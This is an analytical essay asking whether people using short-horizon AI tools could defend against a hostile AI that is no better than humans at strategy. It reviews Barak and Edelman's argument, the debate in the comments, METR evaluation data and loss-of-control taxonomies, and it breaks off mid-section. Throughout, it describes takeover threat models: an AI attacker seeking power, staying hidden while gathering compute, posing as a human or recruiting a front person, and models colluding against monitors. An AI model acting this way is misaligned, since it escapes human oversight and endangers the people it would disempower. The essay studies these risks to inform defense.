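# Can people with AI tools hold off an AI attacker that is no better than humans at strategy?

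## The attacker, the defenders and the premises of the argument

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) defines loss of control roughly as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. The best-known arguments that this could happen assume an AI that surpasses people at everything, including planning. Some writers instead expect AI that far surpasses people at hacking, biology and engineering but gains little or no advantage in long-range strategy, the kind of judgment needed to run a company or a war. People might be able to hold off such an AI, because they would also have AI to do technical work.

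An AI attacker is an AI system, or many copies of one, that acts against people to pursue its own goals. AI-assisted defenders are people and institutions that make the decisions themselves and use AI systems for technical work.

### Two companies with equally good engineers

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman compare two hypothetical companies that sell the same product. One is run by a human chief executive, with AI systems as engineers and advisers. In the other, AI systems fill every post, including chief executive.

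An all-AI company and a human-led company with equally good engineers can each build a working prototype within a week, and neither keeps a lead in chip design for long. Any lasting advantage has to come from a few judgments that nobody can grade in advance, such as whether to sell at a loss for two years to win market share, which country to enter next, and whether a rival is bluffing about a merger. The all-AI company has no dependable advantage if its AI chief executive makes these judgments about as well as a good human one, but if the AI makes them much better, the human-led company falls behind however good its engineers are.

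In the business example, courts and customers constrain both companies, and the loser's staff find other jobs when it goes bankrupt. In a real conflict, an AI attacker can break things instead of making them, and the defenders may not get another chance. The business example also leaves out the risk that the human-led company's engineers secretly work for its competitor, which is a serious possibility when the engineers are AIs.

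### Technical skill and strategic skill

Technical skill is the ability to do bounded work, such as writing code or producing a design, that someone can judge soon after it is done. Strategic skill is the ability to choose long-range plans that succeed against other agents under uncertainty. Designing a bridge is technical work, even though the bridge has to stand for a century, because engineers can calculate its loads before construction. Deciding to build it on the expectation that people will still want to cross there in thirty years is strategic work.

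Job titles match this distinction only loosely. The architect of a large software system makes decisions that succeed or fail years later, and a chief executive spends part of every week on matters that show results within the month. A single operation can also require both skills. An attacker needs technical skill to find a flaw in a bank's software, and strategic skill to decide to keep it secret for two years and to choose which target to use it against.

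An AI can be dangerous without being better than people at strategy. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that catastrophe could come from systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, they make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and that model represents with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people would bring them. Carlsmith counts strategy among the tasks that bring power, along with science, engineering and persuasion, but a system only has to be superior at some such set. An AI that is superhuman at hacking but only as good at strategy as a competent general could therefore qualify. It would understand that controlling servers helps it and could plan to get them, though it wouldn't plan better than the people trying to stop it.

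### Why training may improve the two unevenly

Much recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and changes to score higher. The scores can come from a verifier, which is an easy and reliable way to check an answer, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He considers a task verifiable to the extent that people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and the score can rank solutions by how good they are.

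Patching a security flaw does well on nearly all of these criteria. Engineers mostly agree on whether the flaw is fixed, tests take seconds, a data center can test thousands of candidate patches in parallel, and the share of tests passed gives credit to near misses. A ten-year plan to dominate an industry, by contrast, produces one result after ten years, and that result also depends on luck and on what competitors did. Business historians may still disagree afterwards about whether the plan was any good, and nobody can rerun the decade with a different first step.

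Barak and Edelman point out a further difficulty with long horizons. Suppose a system receives its reward only after *H* steps, and each step has an independent probability *p* of leading to a dead end. The chance that an attempt earns a reward is (1 − *p*)^*H*, which shrinks exponentially as *H* grows. If *p* is 1 percent, about 37 percent of attempts at a 100-step task earn a reward, but only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task does. Chess programs avoid this problem because they can play many games and return to any position to try a different move.

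Strategic skill need not lag, however. Developers can reward intermediate milestones, which shortens the wait for feedback, and models also learn from centuries of writing about war, trade and politics. Skill that a model gains on checkable tasks may also carry over to other tasks, though how far is an open question. The most familiar chart of AI progress provides little evidence on this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, plots the length of the tasks that models can complete. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgment that all the original tasks were automatically scorable and none involved other autonomous agents, so the chart was almost bound by its design to measure technical skill. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly cautions that the speed-up it documents may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

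METR has since added tasks that call for judgment, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is evidence that models are worse at judgment than at work that can be checked, but it is only indirect evidence about strategy, because designing an evaluation differs from outmaneuvering an opponent.

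### Three readings of a strategic plateau

A strategic plateau is the assumption that no AI becomes much better at strategy than the best humans. It can mean at least three things, and which one is true matters to defenders.

One possible explanation is a ceiling on AI: better strategy would help anyone who had it, but AI systems cannot surpass the best humans, perhaps because there is too little training signal. Defenders would then face an opponent only as good as a first-rate general or chief executive. To match it, they would need people that good in charge, and many ministries and companies don't have them. The ceiling might also apply only to one way of training AI. A later method could raise it, and an AI that is superhuman at AI research could plausibly discover that method.

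Another possibility is that extra skill stops helping anyone, human or machine, because the world is too unpredictable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think some tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that no forecaster can remove because the events themselves are partly random. They think humans are already close to the limit on these tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

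If noise is the reason for the plateau, defenders can rely on the plateau for longer, since a smarter model would not overcome the noise. But noise also limits how far ahead defenders can see. Better advisers wouldn't tell them where the attack will come, and the outcome would depend more on resources, spare capacity and luck. Even if events are unpredictable ten years ahead, there is still a good deal of room to predict them better ten days ahead, and an attacker that revises its plan every day may have little use for longer forecasts.

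Alternatively, AI may be behind humans at strategy only for now. The gap already looks small in forecasting, which is one part of strategy. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that humans took the first two places in a season of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, and an AI came third. A temporary lag only gives defenders time, which they would have to use to build protection that still works after AI surpasses them at strategy, such as software with fewer security flaws or factories that can produce vaccines quickly.

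Poor planning by today's models is consistent with all of these readings, so it does little to show which is right. The trend in planning ability as models grow would be more informative. If AI merely lags behind humans, it should keep improving and pass the best of them. If noise is the limit, strong humans and strong AIs should have similar error rates, and more skill should barely help either. The mixture could well differ by task. For example, noise might dominate in elections, while AI might merely lag in negotiation.

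### The five premises

The argument that people with AI tools can hold off such an attacker needs five things to be true, at least approximately.

1. Strategy levels off near human level. The AI attacker plans about as well as the best people do, for whichever of the reasons above.
2. Defenders have comparable technical AI, and enough of it. Good models in a few laboratories don't protect a hospital that is running last year's software.
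3. The defenders' tools are aligned. An aligned tool is an AI system that does what its users intend, including when they cannot check it.
4. Attack is not far easier than defense. The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend, relative to a defender, to succeed. Equal tools don't help much if one cheap pathogen takes a thousand times its cost to stop.
5. Timing and willingness to take risks do not decide the outcome. The attacker may choose when and where the conflict begins, and an AI that expects people to shut it down may accept a gamble that no government would.

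*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a later essay by Boaz Barak, one of the two writers who proposed the company comparison, gives the reasoning behind the premises on supply and attack costs. Barak argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea might have ruled the world two hundred years ago with its present arsenal, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries have weapons too. Barak treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and divides its uses into attack, defense and ordinary business. A society can therefore own nearly all the world's AI hardware and still be badly defended if it uses nearly all of it for ordinary business.

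Barak concedes that the safe ratio of defense to attack could shift. As an invented example, suppose the attacker runs on 1 percent of the world's AI hardware. If defense takes ten times as much hardware as attack, defenders need 10 percent of the world's supply, which is expensive but possible. If it takes two hundred times as much, they need twice the hardware that exists. A larger supply of tools can therefore make up for a moderate advantage to attack, but not an extreme one. It also can't fix misalignment, because extra copies of a tool that serves the attacker strengthen the attacker.

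Barak argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence if aligned systems outweigh it, and this conclusion doesn't depend on a strategic plateau. But a plateau would let people keep making the decisions. If AI were far better than humans at strategy, defenders could keep up only by handing strategy to their own AI and following plans they couldn't judge. They would then need that AI to be aligned when it makes ten-year plans as well as when it writes code. With a plateau, they need to trust their tools on a narrower range of work. Verifiers can check only part of that work, because code can pass every test and still contain a deliberate flaw.

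### Harm, catastrophe and permanent takeover

Whether the defenders hold off an attacker depends on which of three outcomes they are trying to prevent: harm, catastrophe or permanent takeover. Harm is damage that existing institutions can absorb, such as a stolen database or a week without hospital computers. In a catastrophe, large numbers of people die or whole economies fail, but people can still regain control. In a permanent takeover, people lose control and cannot get it back, whether or not they survive.

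Other reports draw similar distinctions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, sort scenarios by severity and by how hard the damage is to interrupt. Their mildest class, "deviation", covers losses below about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapt from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control is very damaging but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control covers maximally severe and permanent events such as human extinction. They exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain, so permanent takeover is a wider category than their strict class. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) focuses on whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and its examples of the impossible case include worlds in which humanity survives but is completely marginalized.

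Carlsmith also treats these as separate steps and assigns each its own probability. One premise is that AI systems will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. A further premise is that this will lead to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. An active opponent makes the second step more likely than it would be after an ordinary accident such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up, because an opponent can also obstruct the people trying to repair the damage.

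Defenders may well fail to prevent harm but still prevent a takeover. An attacker can do harm by finding one hospital with an unpatched server. To take over permanently, it has to keep disabling or outlasting everyone who could reverse the result, including rival governments, armies and the operators of data centers it doesn't control. Barak suggests that the difficulty of very large attacks may rise faster than their size, noting that killing a thousand people in a single terror attack is much harder than killing as many in several smaller ones. That would favor the defenders against the largest attacks, provided they are still intact when those attacks come. An engineered pandemic that emptied power stations and chip factories of workers could fall well short of a takeover and still leave people without the computing power they need to defend against the next attack.

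## The case that AI tools cancel an AI's advantage

Barak and Edelman published the essay with the two-company comparison in 2022. They accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a system far better than any living person across many fields, and that some AI systems will be able to carry out plans lasting years. They argue that people could still keep control. They did not fully agree with each other, and they say the essay is closer to Barak's views than to Edelman's.

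### People with tools against an AI with long-term goals

Chess programs beat the best human players so easily that a serious match is no longer possible. Barak and Edelman think chess is a misleading model for a conflict with AI, because the human plays without a computer. In a real conflict, people would use every tool they had. The relevant contest is therefore between people with "short-term AI" and a "long-term AI", which may use short-term AI as well.

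"Short-term" and "long-term" describe an AI's goals. By the essay's definition, an AI has a goal if pursuing it is the simplest explanation of the AI's past actions. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and choosing the stocks that will do best next week are short-term goals. Raising a company's market value over the next decade is a long-term goal, and so is taking over the world, which requires planning over years and around many other agents. Short-term AI can still act in the world, for example by driving a car or trading shares, as long as each job ends soon.

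Barak and Edelman argue that people will lose control only if two hypotheses are both true. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. The second is that, in several key domains, *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so a country or company that used only AIs with short-term goals would be at a severe disadvantage.

They grant that a powerful long-term AI may exist, so their case depends on short-term AIs being powerful too. A hostile AI has to overpower the people of its own time, who will have better tools than people have today. Suppose it needs to break into computer networks, design drugs and build chips. If short-term systems can do all of this equally well, its opponents can use them, and its only remaining advantage is in deciding what to do with them.

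Even if such tools can exist, defenders could still lose, because the premises about supply, alignment and the cost of attack could be false. Edelman accepted in the comments under the essay that the argument should lower some people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe but does not rule catastrophe out.

### Whether short-term tools can be as powerful

Barak and Edelman expect developers to keep training powerful systems on short-term objectives, partly because rewards at the end of a long plan arrive so rarely. Their main example is the language model, which learns by predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word. They doubt that learning on the job would change such a model much. A worker who reads or hears ten pages a day takes in about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 2 million a year. At that rate, a trillion tokens of training data would take a worker about 500,000 years.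 (The essay gives 5 million, but the slip makes no difference to the point.)

Barak and Edelman think a system trained on short tasks is unlikely to develop long-term goals. They give the example of a language model that writes "blah" over and over. The first few repetitions are poor predictions of what a person would write, but after about ten of them the next "blah" is very easy to predict. A model that maximized its total score for a page would therefore fill the page with blahs, despite the early losses. GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, did not do this, because its training rewarded each prediction of human text separately. They concede in a footnote that training in short episodes could produce long-term goals by accident. Two alignment researchers who commented on the essay, Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, took that possibility more seriously, but it matters more for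 whether defenders can trust their tools than for how powerful the tools are.

Another suggestion is that developers could take a long-term system apart and keep the useful pieces. Stockfish's programmers borrowed ideas for their chess engine, which had many hand-written rules, from AlphaZero, which had taught itself to play. Stockfish later overtook engines trained in AlphaZero's way. But borrowing ideas is much easier than removing a working part from a neural network without taking the network's goals with it. Edelman agreed with Christiano that such extraction would probably be extremely hard.

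People can also use discoveries they could not have made. Physicists took centuries to arrive at quantum mechanics, yet undergraduates now learn it. Barak and Edelman infer that a complex system could explain its reasoning to a much simpler checker. Such checking works well for a proof or a vaccine design, but less well for a plan whose merits nobody can check until it has succeeded.

If an AI could quickly rewrite itself into something much stronger, its opponents' tools would soon be out of date. Barak and Edelman answer that AI performance seems to follow scaling laws, which are regular relationships between performance and the amount of data and computing power. If these laws set firm limits, better software alone can improve an AI only so much. Christiano objected that research keeps improving these relationships. Edelman replied that, in the published results he had seen, a better design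 mostly reduced the computing power needed by a fixed factor. In that case, a side with a worse design could keep up by buying, say, three times as many chips. A government with most of the world's chips could afford that, but one that was already behind could not.

### How far ahead skill helps

Barak and Edelman argue that the ability to process information brings diminishing returns as plans reach further into the future, which would limit how much an AI could gain over people with equal tools by planning better. Their model is weather forecasting. Over a few days, forecasters with large computer simulations do far better than anyone using a simple rule. Over longer periods, their forecasts drift toward the seasonal average, which anyone can look up. Skill therefore helps most in a middle range. The essay cites similar advice from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting,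 who tells forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on those in between.

The mathematics of chaos explains why extra skill helps so little at long range. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. If errors double every two days, a forecaster who measures the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately can predict the weather only about twenty days further ahead. This is because an error grows a thousandfold in about ten doublings (2^10 is roughly 1,000). Barak and Edelman claim only that economies and wars become unpredictable in a similar way, not that they are chaotic in the strict sense.

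Twenty extra days would add almost nothing to a ten-year plan, but they could decide a conflict that lasts a month. The horizon argument is therefore much less reassuring about a short crisis than about a slow takeover, in which an AI has to build up companies or win elections over many years. Unlike a weather forecaster, a strategist can also change what happens next, for example by bribing an official instead of guessing how the official will vote.

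### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

Barak and Edelman test the argument by imagining two ways a company might use AI for its largest decisions. In the first, the AI is an adviser that simulates the consequences of a decision and makes suggestions, and a person decides. The adviser has to explain how its suggestion would improve something people can measure, such as revenue or market share.

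In the other, the AI is chief executive and chooses a whole strategy. The company would have to trust the AI blindly, because the strategy's steps may show no progress, it pays off only if the company follows it to the end, and nobody can briefly explain why it is good. The essay compares such a strategy to a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only to someone who can search an enormous tree of moves and countermoves.

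If the best strategies have short explanations, a person with an AI adviser can use them, and the AI chief executive has little advantage. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that the best business strategies cannot be explained. In chess, each piece goes exactly where the player puts it, but a company's plan might depend on twenty guesses about customers and competitors. Even if each guess is independently 90 percent likely to be right, all twenty are right only about 12 percent of the time.

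They also consider an AI whose superhuman intuition leads it to excellent decisions it can't explain. They can't rule this out, but they found no sign of it in the AI of 2022. They think the instincts of great chief executives are often about which measure to put first, such as users' experience over short-term profit. Other people can understand and adopt such a priority.

An AI attacker, unlike an AI chief executive, has no board to persuade. It can follow a plan that nobody else understands, while defenders who insist on explanations will reject some good advice. How much this hurts defenders depends on how often good strategies are hard to explain. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies led Germany to expect the main attack at Calais. The deception took great ingenuity to carry out, but a defender could have understood the idea in one sentence. Still, being able to understand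 such a plan doesn't help a defender who doesn't suspect it exists.

### Swedish test scores and the people who lead

Barak and Edelman's essay takes its only statistical evidence about leaders from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which matched Swedish men's careers to their results in military enlistment tests. The military tested about 90 percent of men born between 1951 and 1980, nearly all of them at 18 or 19. It scored cognitive ability from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and about half a standard deviation per point. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and someone one standard deviation above the mean scores higher than about 84 percent of people.

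| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
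| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Heads of large firms earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman reason that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers.

The test could not have identified such people, because its top band includes everyone above about 1.75 standard deviations, roughly the top 4 percent. A group of people who were all at three standard deviations would average a score of 9, which the table's method would convert to only two standard deviations. But other data support the conclusion that most chief executives are not that exceptional. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2015) used the same kind of enlistment records for 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran companies. Among the heads of large companies, 17 percent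 were in the top 4 percent of the population for cognitive ability, about four times the proportion expected by chance, and more than 80 percent were below the top band.

Cognitive scores also rise with responsibility, from 0.4 standard deviations for the smallest firms in the table to 0.85 for the largest. Dal Bó and colleagues found a similar increase in ability from unsuccessful candidates for local councils to members of parliament. Someone who thinks cognitive ability matters a great deal for strategy could cite these comparisons as easily as Barak and Edelman cite the doctors.

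Besides testing cognitive ability, the military had psychologists interview the men and rate qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Adams and colleagues found that this rating predicted who became a chief executive better than the cognitive score did. The typical head of a large company was in the top 5 percent on cognitive ability, the interview rating and height combined. Yet men in management who had better combinations and did not get such a job during the seven years of the study outnumbered the heads of large companies by more than a hundred to one. Something else, perhaps experience, contacts or luck, must account for much of who gets these jobs.

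All of this concerns who gets the job, not how well they do it. Barak and Edelman answer in a footnote that companies pay chief executives so much that they would hire smarter ones if it helped. That assumes boards can tell who would do better, but they also observe that people often disagree about whether a chief executive succeeded. Comparing company results wouldn't easily settle the matter either, because, as Adams and colleagues point out, market forces make the link between managers' talent and company performance hard to detect.

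The Swedish data are weakest on the case that matters here, a strategist far outside the human range. Doctors and the heads of large firms differ by about a third of a standard deviation, and both groups have human memories and working hours. The records suggest that a small advantage in test scores will not make an AI attacker a great strategist, but they can't show that a very large advantage would be useless, or that an AI would be better only at the abilities the test measured.

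Christiano called this the weakest part of the essay. He argued that competent chief executives are quite smart, that different cognitive abilities are only loosely related, and that long experience also drives their performance. Edelman agreed that it "might be the weakest". He wrote that good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning is very hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty about the thesis. But he added that even if smarter chief executives do perform better, AI tools might fully substitute for the extra intelligence.

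The attacker would have the same AI tools, so the tools can cancel its advantage only if they shrink the difference between a good strategist and a better one. Chess shows that this can happen. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and engines consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the humans would add nothing. Two people using the same modern engine would play about equally well, regardless of their own skill. But they would be playing whatever moves the engine chose, whereas AI-assisted defenders want to make their own decisions. Their tools would have to do the supporting work, such as simulations and intelligence analysis, so well that the remaining differences in judgment hardly mattered.

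### Kosoy's objections and Barak's replies

Kosoy argued in the comments that the essay misapplies chaos theory. A chaotic system loses the traces of its starting point if it stays within a bounded range of states. The weather does this, so today's measurements can't improve a forecast for the distant future beyond the climate average. Wealth and technology have no such bound on any scale that matters now. They have kept growing without settling into a stable pattern, and Kosoy thinks this leaves ample room for an AI to be better at long-term planning.

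A simple calculation supports the objection. If an attacker and the defenders start with equal resources, and the attacker's grow by 10 percent a year while the defenders' grow by 7 percent, the attacker has about 74 percent more after twenty years. The attacker only has to keep making slightly better use of what it has to build this lead, without predicting what will happen in year fifteen.

Barak replied that one can separate the future into a trend and a chaotic remainder. A fairly simple rule predicts the trend about as well as anything can, and the remainder is noise in the long run. Noise also tends to degrade highly complex rules more than simple ones. He cited theorems from the analysis of Boolean functions, which are rules that turn a set of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer.

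A standard example shows what he means. Suppose an observer records 101 yes-or-no facts and has a 1 percent chance of getting each one wrong. The observer can tell whether most of the answers are yes about 95 percent of the time, but can tell whether the number of yeses is odd or even only about 56 percent of the time, because a single mistake reverses that result. An intricate plan resembles the odd-or-even question because everything has to go as expected.

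Kosoy was not persuaded and wanted a more rigorous argument. Kosoy replied that fast and slow processes influence each other, so a planner can begin with the slow ones and work backward to what to do now. Barak's theorems give a reason to prefer simple plans to intricate ones, but not to prefer people to AI, since an AI attacker could also have a very simple plan, which is to get more computing power, stay hidden and wait. Whether Kosoy's point hurts the defenders depends on where the attacker's faster growth comes from. Defenders can use the same tools to match growth that comes from better engineering, but tools for technical work may not be enough if the growth comes from better choices about what to acquire and whom to deal with.

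Kosoy also thought the claim about leaders defied common sense, since business acumen, charisma and military genius all seem to exist. On this view, test scores stop being informative above a certain level because people at that level have different strengths. Barak did not deny that talent exists, but thought the best leaders combined their talents with a situation that suited them. Steve Jobs made Apple the largest company in the world but failed at NeXT, the computer company he ran between his two periods at Apple, and Abraham Lincoln might not have handled the energy crisis of the 1970s equally well.

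Kosoy answered that the same is true of any skill. A brilliant mathematician may prove one great theorem and get nowhere with another, but nobody concludes that mathematical talent is unimportant. Circumstances matter even more when capable opponents compete, but a large enough gap in talent can still produce a lopsided result. This seems right. Barak's examples suggest that strategic skill carries over imperfectly from one setting to another, which would be a problem for an attacker that had trained mostly in simulations, but they don't suggest that more skill stops helping just above the level of the best people.

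Barak also argued that people would put an AI in charge only if it were better than human leaders by a huge margin, because they would start out suspicious of it. Kosoy thought such a margin entirely possible. An AI with ordinary strategic skill could also pose as a person, or recruit someone to act as its public face in return for money and status, so the public's reluctance to appoint an AI offers defenders little protection.

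The last objection concerns efficiency. Barak and Edelman borrow the idea of universality from computer science. Once a computer passes a certain threshold, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. They suggest that people passed a similar threshold long ago, and that what humanity can achieve now depends on the resources of the whole system, including language, books and the internet. Isaac Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he had more earlier work to build on, not because he was smarter. A cleverer individual mind, human or artificial, might then make less difference than people expect.

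Kosoy replied that two universal computers can differ enormously in speed, and that two learning methods can eventually reach the same answers while one needs far less data. AI systems might also combine their efforts better than people do, because people communicate slowly and don't fully trust each other. Barak answered that the right comparison is between whole systems. A person with ten times the memory and speed would accomplish more, but short-term AI would help people with the tasks that require memory and speed.

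His answer works for searching a million documents. It is less convincing about learning from few examples, which is especially important in strategy because wars and industrial revolutions are rare. An AI that could learn more from each one would have an advantage that faster search would not remove. The language models described in the essay needed far more data than people do, training on hundreds of thousands of times as much text as a worker takes in each year. Kosoy also doubted that people could easily specify the short-term jobs that would let a person with tools match a scaled-up mind.

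### Barak's position since 2022

Barak now works on OpenAI's alignment team and is still a professor at Harvard. In his more recent essays, he neither withdraws the horizon argument nor relies on it. By January 2025, when he published *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he was basing the case on relative power instead. In that essay, he also doubted that a lack of intelligence is usually what limits attackers. He thought many large surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and September 11, would not have happened if the attackers had been better at predicting the results, because the attacks mostly failed to advance the attackers' aims.

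A few months later, in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), Barak dropped the idea that useful tools should have short horizons. He described obedient AI that could plan and carry out arbitrarily complex tasks, such as developing fusion power or curing cancer. Safety now depended on the tools following instructions and reporting honestly, whereas in 2022 it had depended partly on their pursuing only short-term goals. Barak thought the world could cope with some bad AIs as long as the vast majority of the computing power used to run AI went to obedient systems working for responsible people, and society did the work needed to give defenders the advantage.

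Barak went further in July 2026, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* An OpenAI model had recently refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and even a summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages. Barak concluded that the model could clearly "conceive and execute long-term plans". He also wrote that a player with a significant intelligence advantage could predict an opponent's strategy and use strategies the opponent doesn't know about. That is close to the "three-dimensional chess" he and Edelman had played down four years earlier.

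The conflict with the 2022 essay is smaller than it looks. Barak and Edelman claimed that AI would have little competitive advantage in long-term planning, not that it would be incapable of it. Their definition of technical work also includes mathematical proofs of any length, because mathematicians can check a proof when it is finished. Barak still seems to think the distant future is very hard to predict. In a 2026 comment, Barak advised safety researchers to choose work with a measurable effect within a few years, because what comes later is extremely uncertain.

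Barak's comments on strange new strategies are harder to reconcile with the original argument. If a smarter opponent has moves that people can't imagine, an adviser with a short horizon may not find them either. He again proposes making sure that good actors have much more computing power than bad ones and use it wisely, but the defenders' AI might then have to find the unfamiliar strategies itself.

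His optimism now rests partly on how current models behave. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he reported that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could use models to monitor other models. He was much gloomier about governments, which he thought were doing too little to prepare for AI in biology and hacking. Barak has also described two developments that would undermine the monitoring. Models might begin to show long-term goals of their own that persisted whether they were doing a job or checking another model's work. Companies might also replace many separate agents, each with limited information, with a single AI that has access to all the information and talks to everyone.

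## Whether AI strategy levels off near human level

When Barak and Edelman published their essay in 2022, AI systems could work on their own for a few minutes at most, so there was little evidence about how they would handle long plans. Researchers have since compared AI with people on long software projects, research decisions, forecasting, negotiation and persuasion. All of these tasks differ from outmaneuvering an opponent for years, some more than others.

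### Reinforcement learning after 2022

The essay said reinforcement learning had achieved "very limited success" outside games and other simple settings. That was fair in 2022 but soon stopped being true. Reinforcement learning has since driven gains in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America notes.

Kinniment and colleagues track progress with METR's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which means it grows roughly tenfold a year.

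The essay's warning that the training signal fades as tasks get longer assumes that the only reward comes at the end. In the earlier example of a 1,000-step task, only one attempt in 23,000 earned a reward. If developers can divide that task into ten stages, save the progress after each one and grade each stage separately, about 37 percent of attempts at a stage earn a reward. A software project divides into stages fairly naturally, but a war doesn't, because an army can win ten battles in a row and still lose the war by exhausting itself.

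Christiano agreed in the comments that AI would find it harder to learn complex skills that people can judge only after a long time. But he listed reasons why this might matter less than it seems. Most long tasks may offer plenty of early feedback to someone who knows what to look for. People are also bad at long tasks, so AI need not be at a disadvantage. And much of what looks like long-range planning may be ordinary short-range reasoning repeated many times.

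### Kokotajlo's bet

Barak went further in the same comments, suggesting that the current way of training AI was "almost in direct contradiction to long-term goals". He reasoned that a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needs about 100 billion training steps, so developers need a score they can compute quickly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, asked whether Barak was predicting that AIs in, say, 2026 would be unable to work mostly on their own for long periods in diverse environments. If so, Kokotajlo was interested in betting against him. Barak instead predicted that an AI working alone for long periods would do so through pieces that each made short-term progress people could interpret. For example, a self-driving car might cross the United States, but as a series of short drives. Its developers would not train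 it by repeatedly sending it out and rewarding it only if it reached Los Angeles.

Kokotajlo thought this was very different from the original claim and that the two of them might agree after all. He still expected some training on final outcomes and doubted that people would find the resulting systems easy to interpret.

Kokotajlo has turned out to be mostly right on the question he first asked, at least for software. Barak's forecast has held up in part. Agents do work through steps such as writing a function and running a test, and people can usually read those steps. But developers also reward models for the final result. Christiano expected a little of this training to make a model better at choosing among humanlike steps. He thought a lot of it could produce plans that people can't break down into steps they understand, although that might take a very large amount of computing.

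### Long jobs outside the tests

A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily complete every 27-hour job without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

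In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from such figures that the best-known charts badly overstate what AI can do, and argues that the gap between forecasts and workplace data is growing. That may be so, but OpenAI's own figures doubled or nearly tripled in seven months, so they aren't evidence that progress on real work is leveling off.

Part of the gap comes from what people know about their own workplace. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its tasks are self-contained, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with existing code. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. That knowledge should help defenders a little, because a hospital's administrators already know which servers matter, while an attacker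 has to find out.

Another METR measure suggests that models have difficulty sustaining progress as a project gets larger. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two with 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further 1 percent cost about $2,500 in human labor.

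Six AI models then started from one of the later records and could spend up to $10,000 per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found speed-ups of about 1 and 1.5 percent. No model had an estimated horizon above $3,300, and beyond that budget people were the better value. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the models' ideas usable in principle, but many weren't very original. Stronger models have come out since.

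### Research judgment

Choosing which experiment to run is closer to strategy than writing the code for it is. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. The person or model being tested decided what to try and how to interpret the results, but wrote no code. A separate AI, Claude Opus 4.8, carried out every experiment without knowing whether it was working for a human or a model. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for 40 hours.

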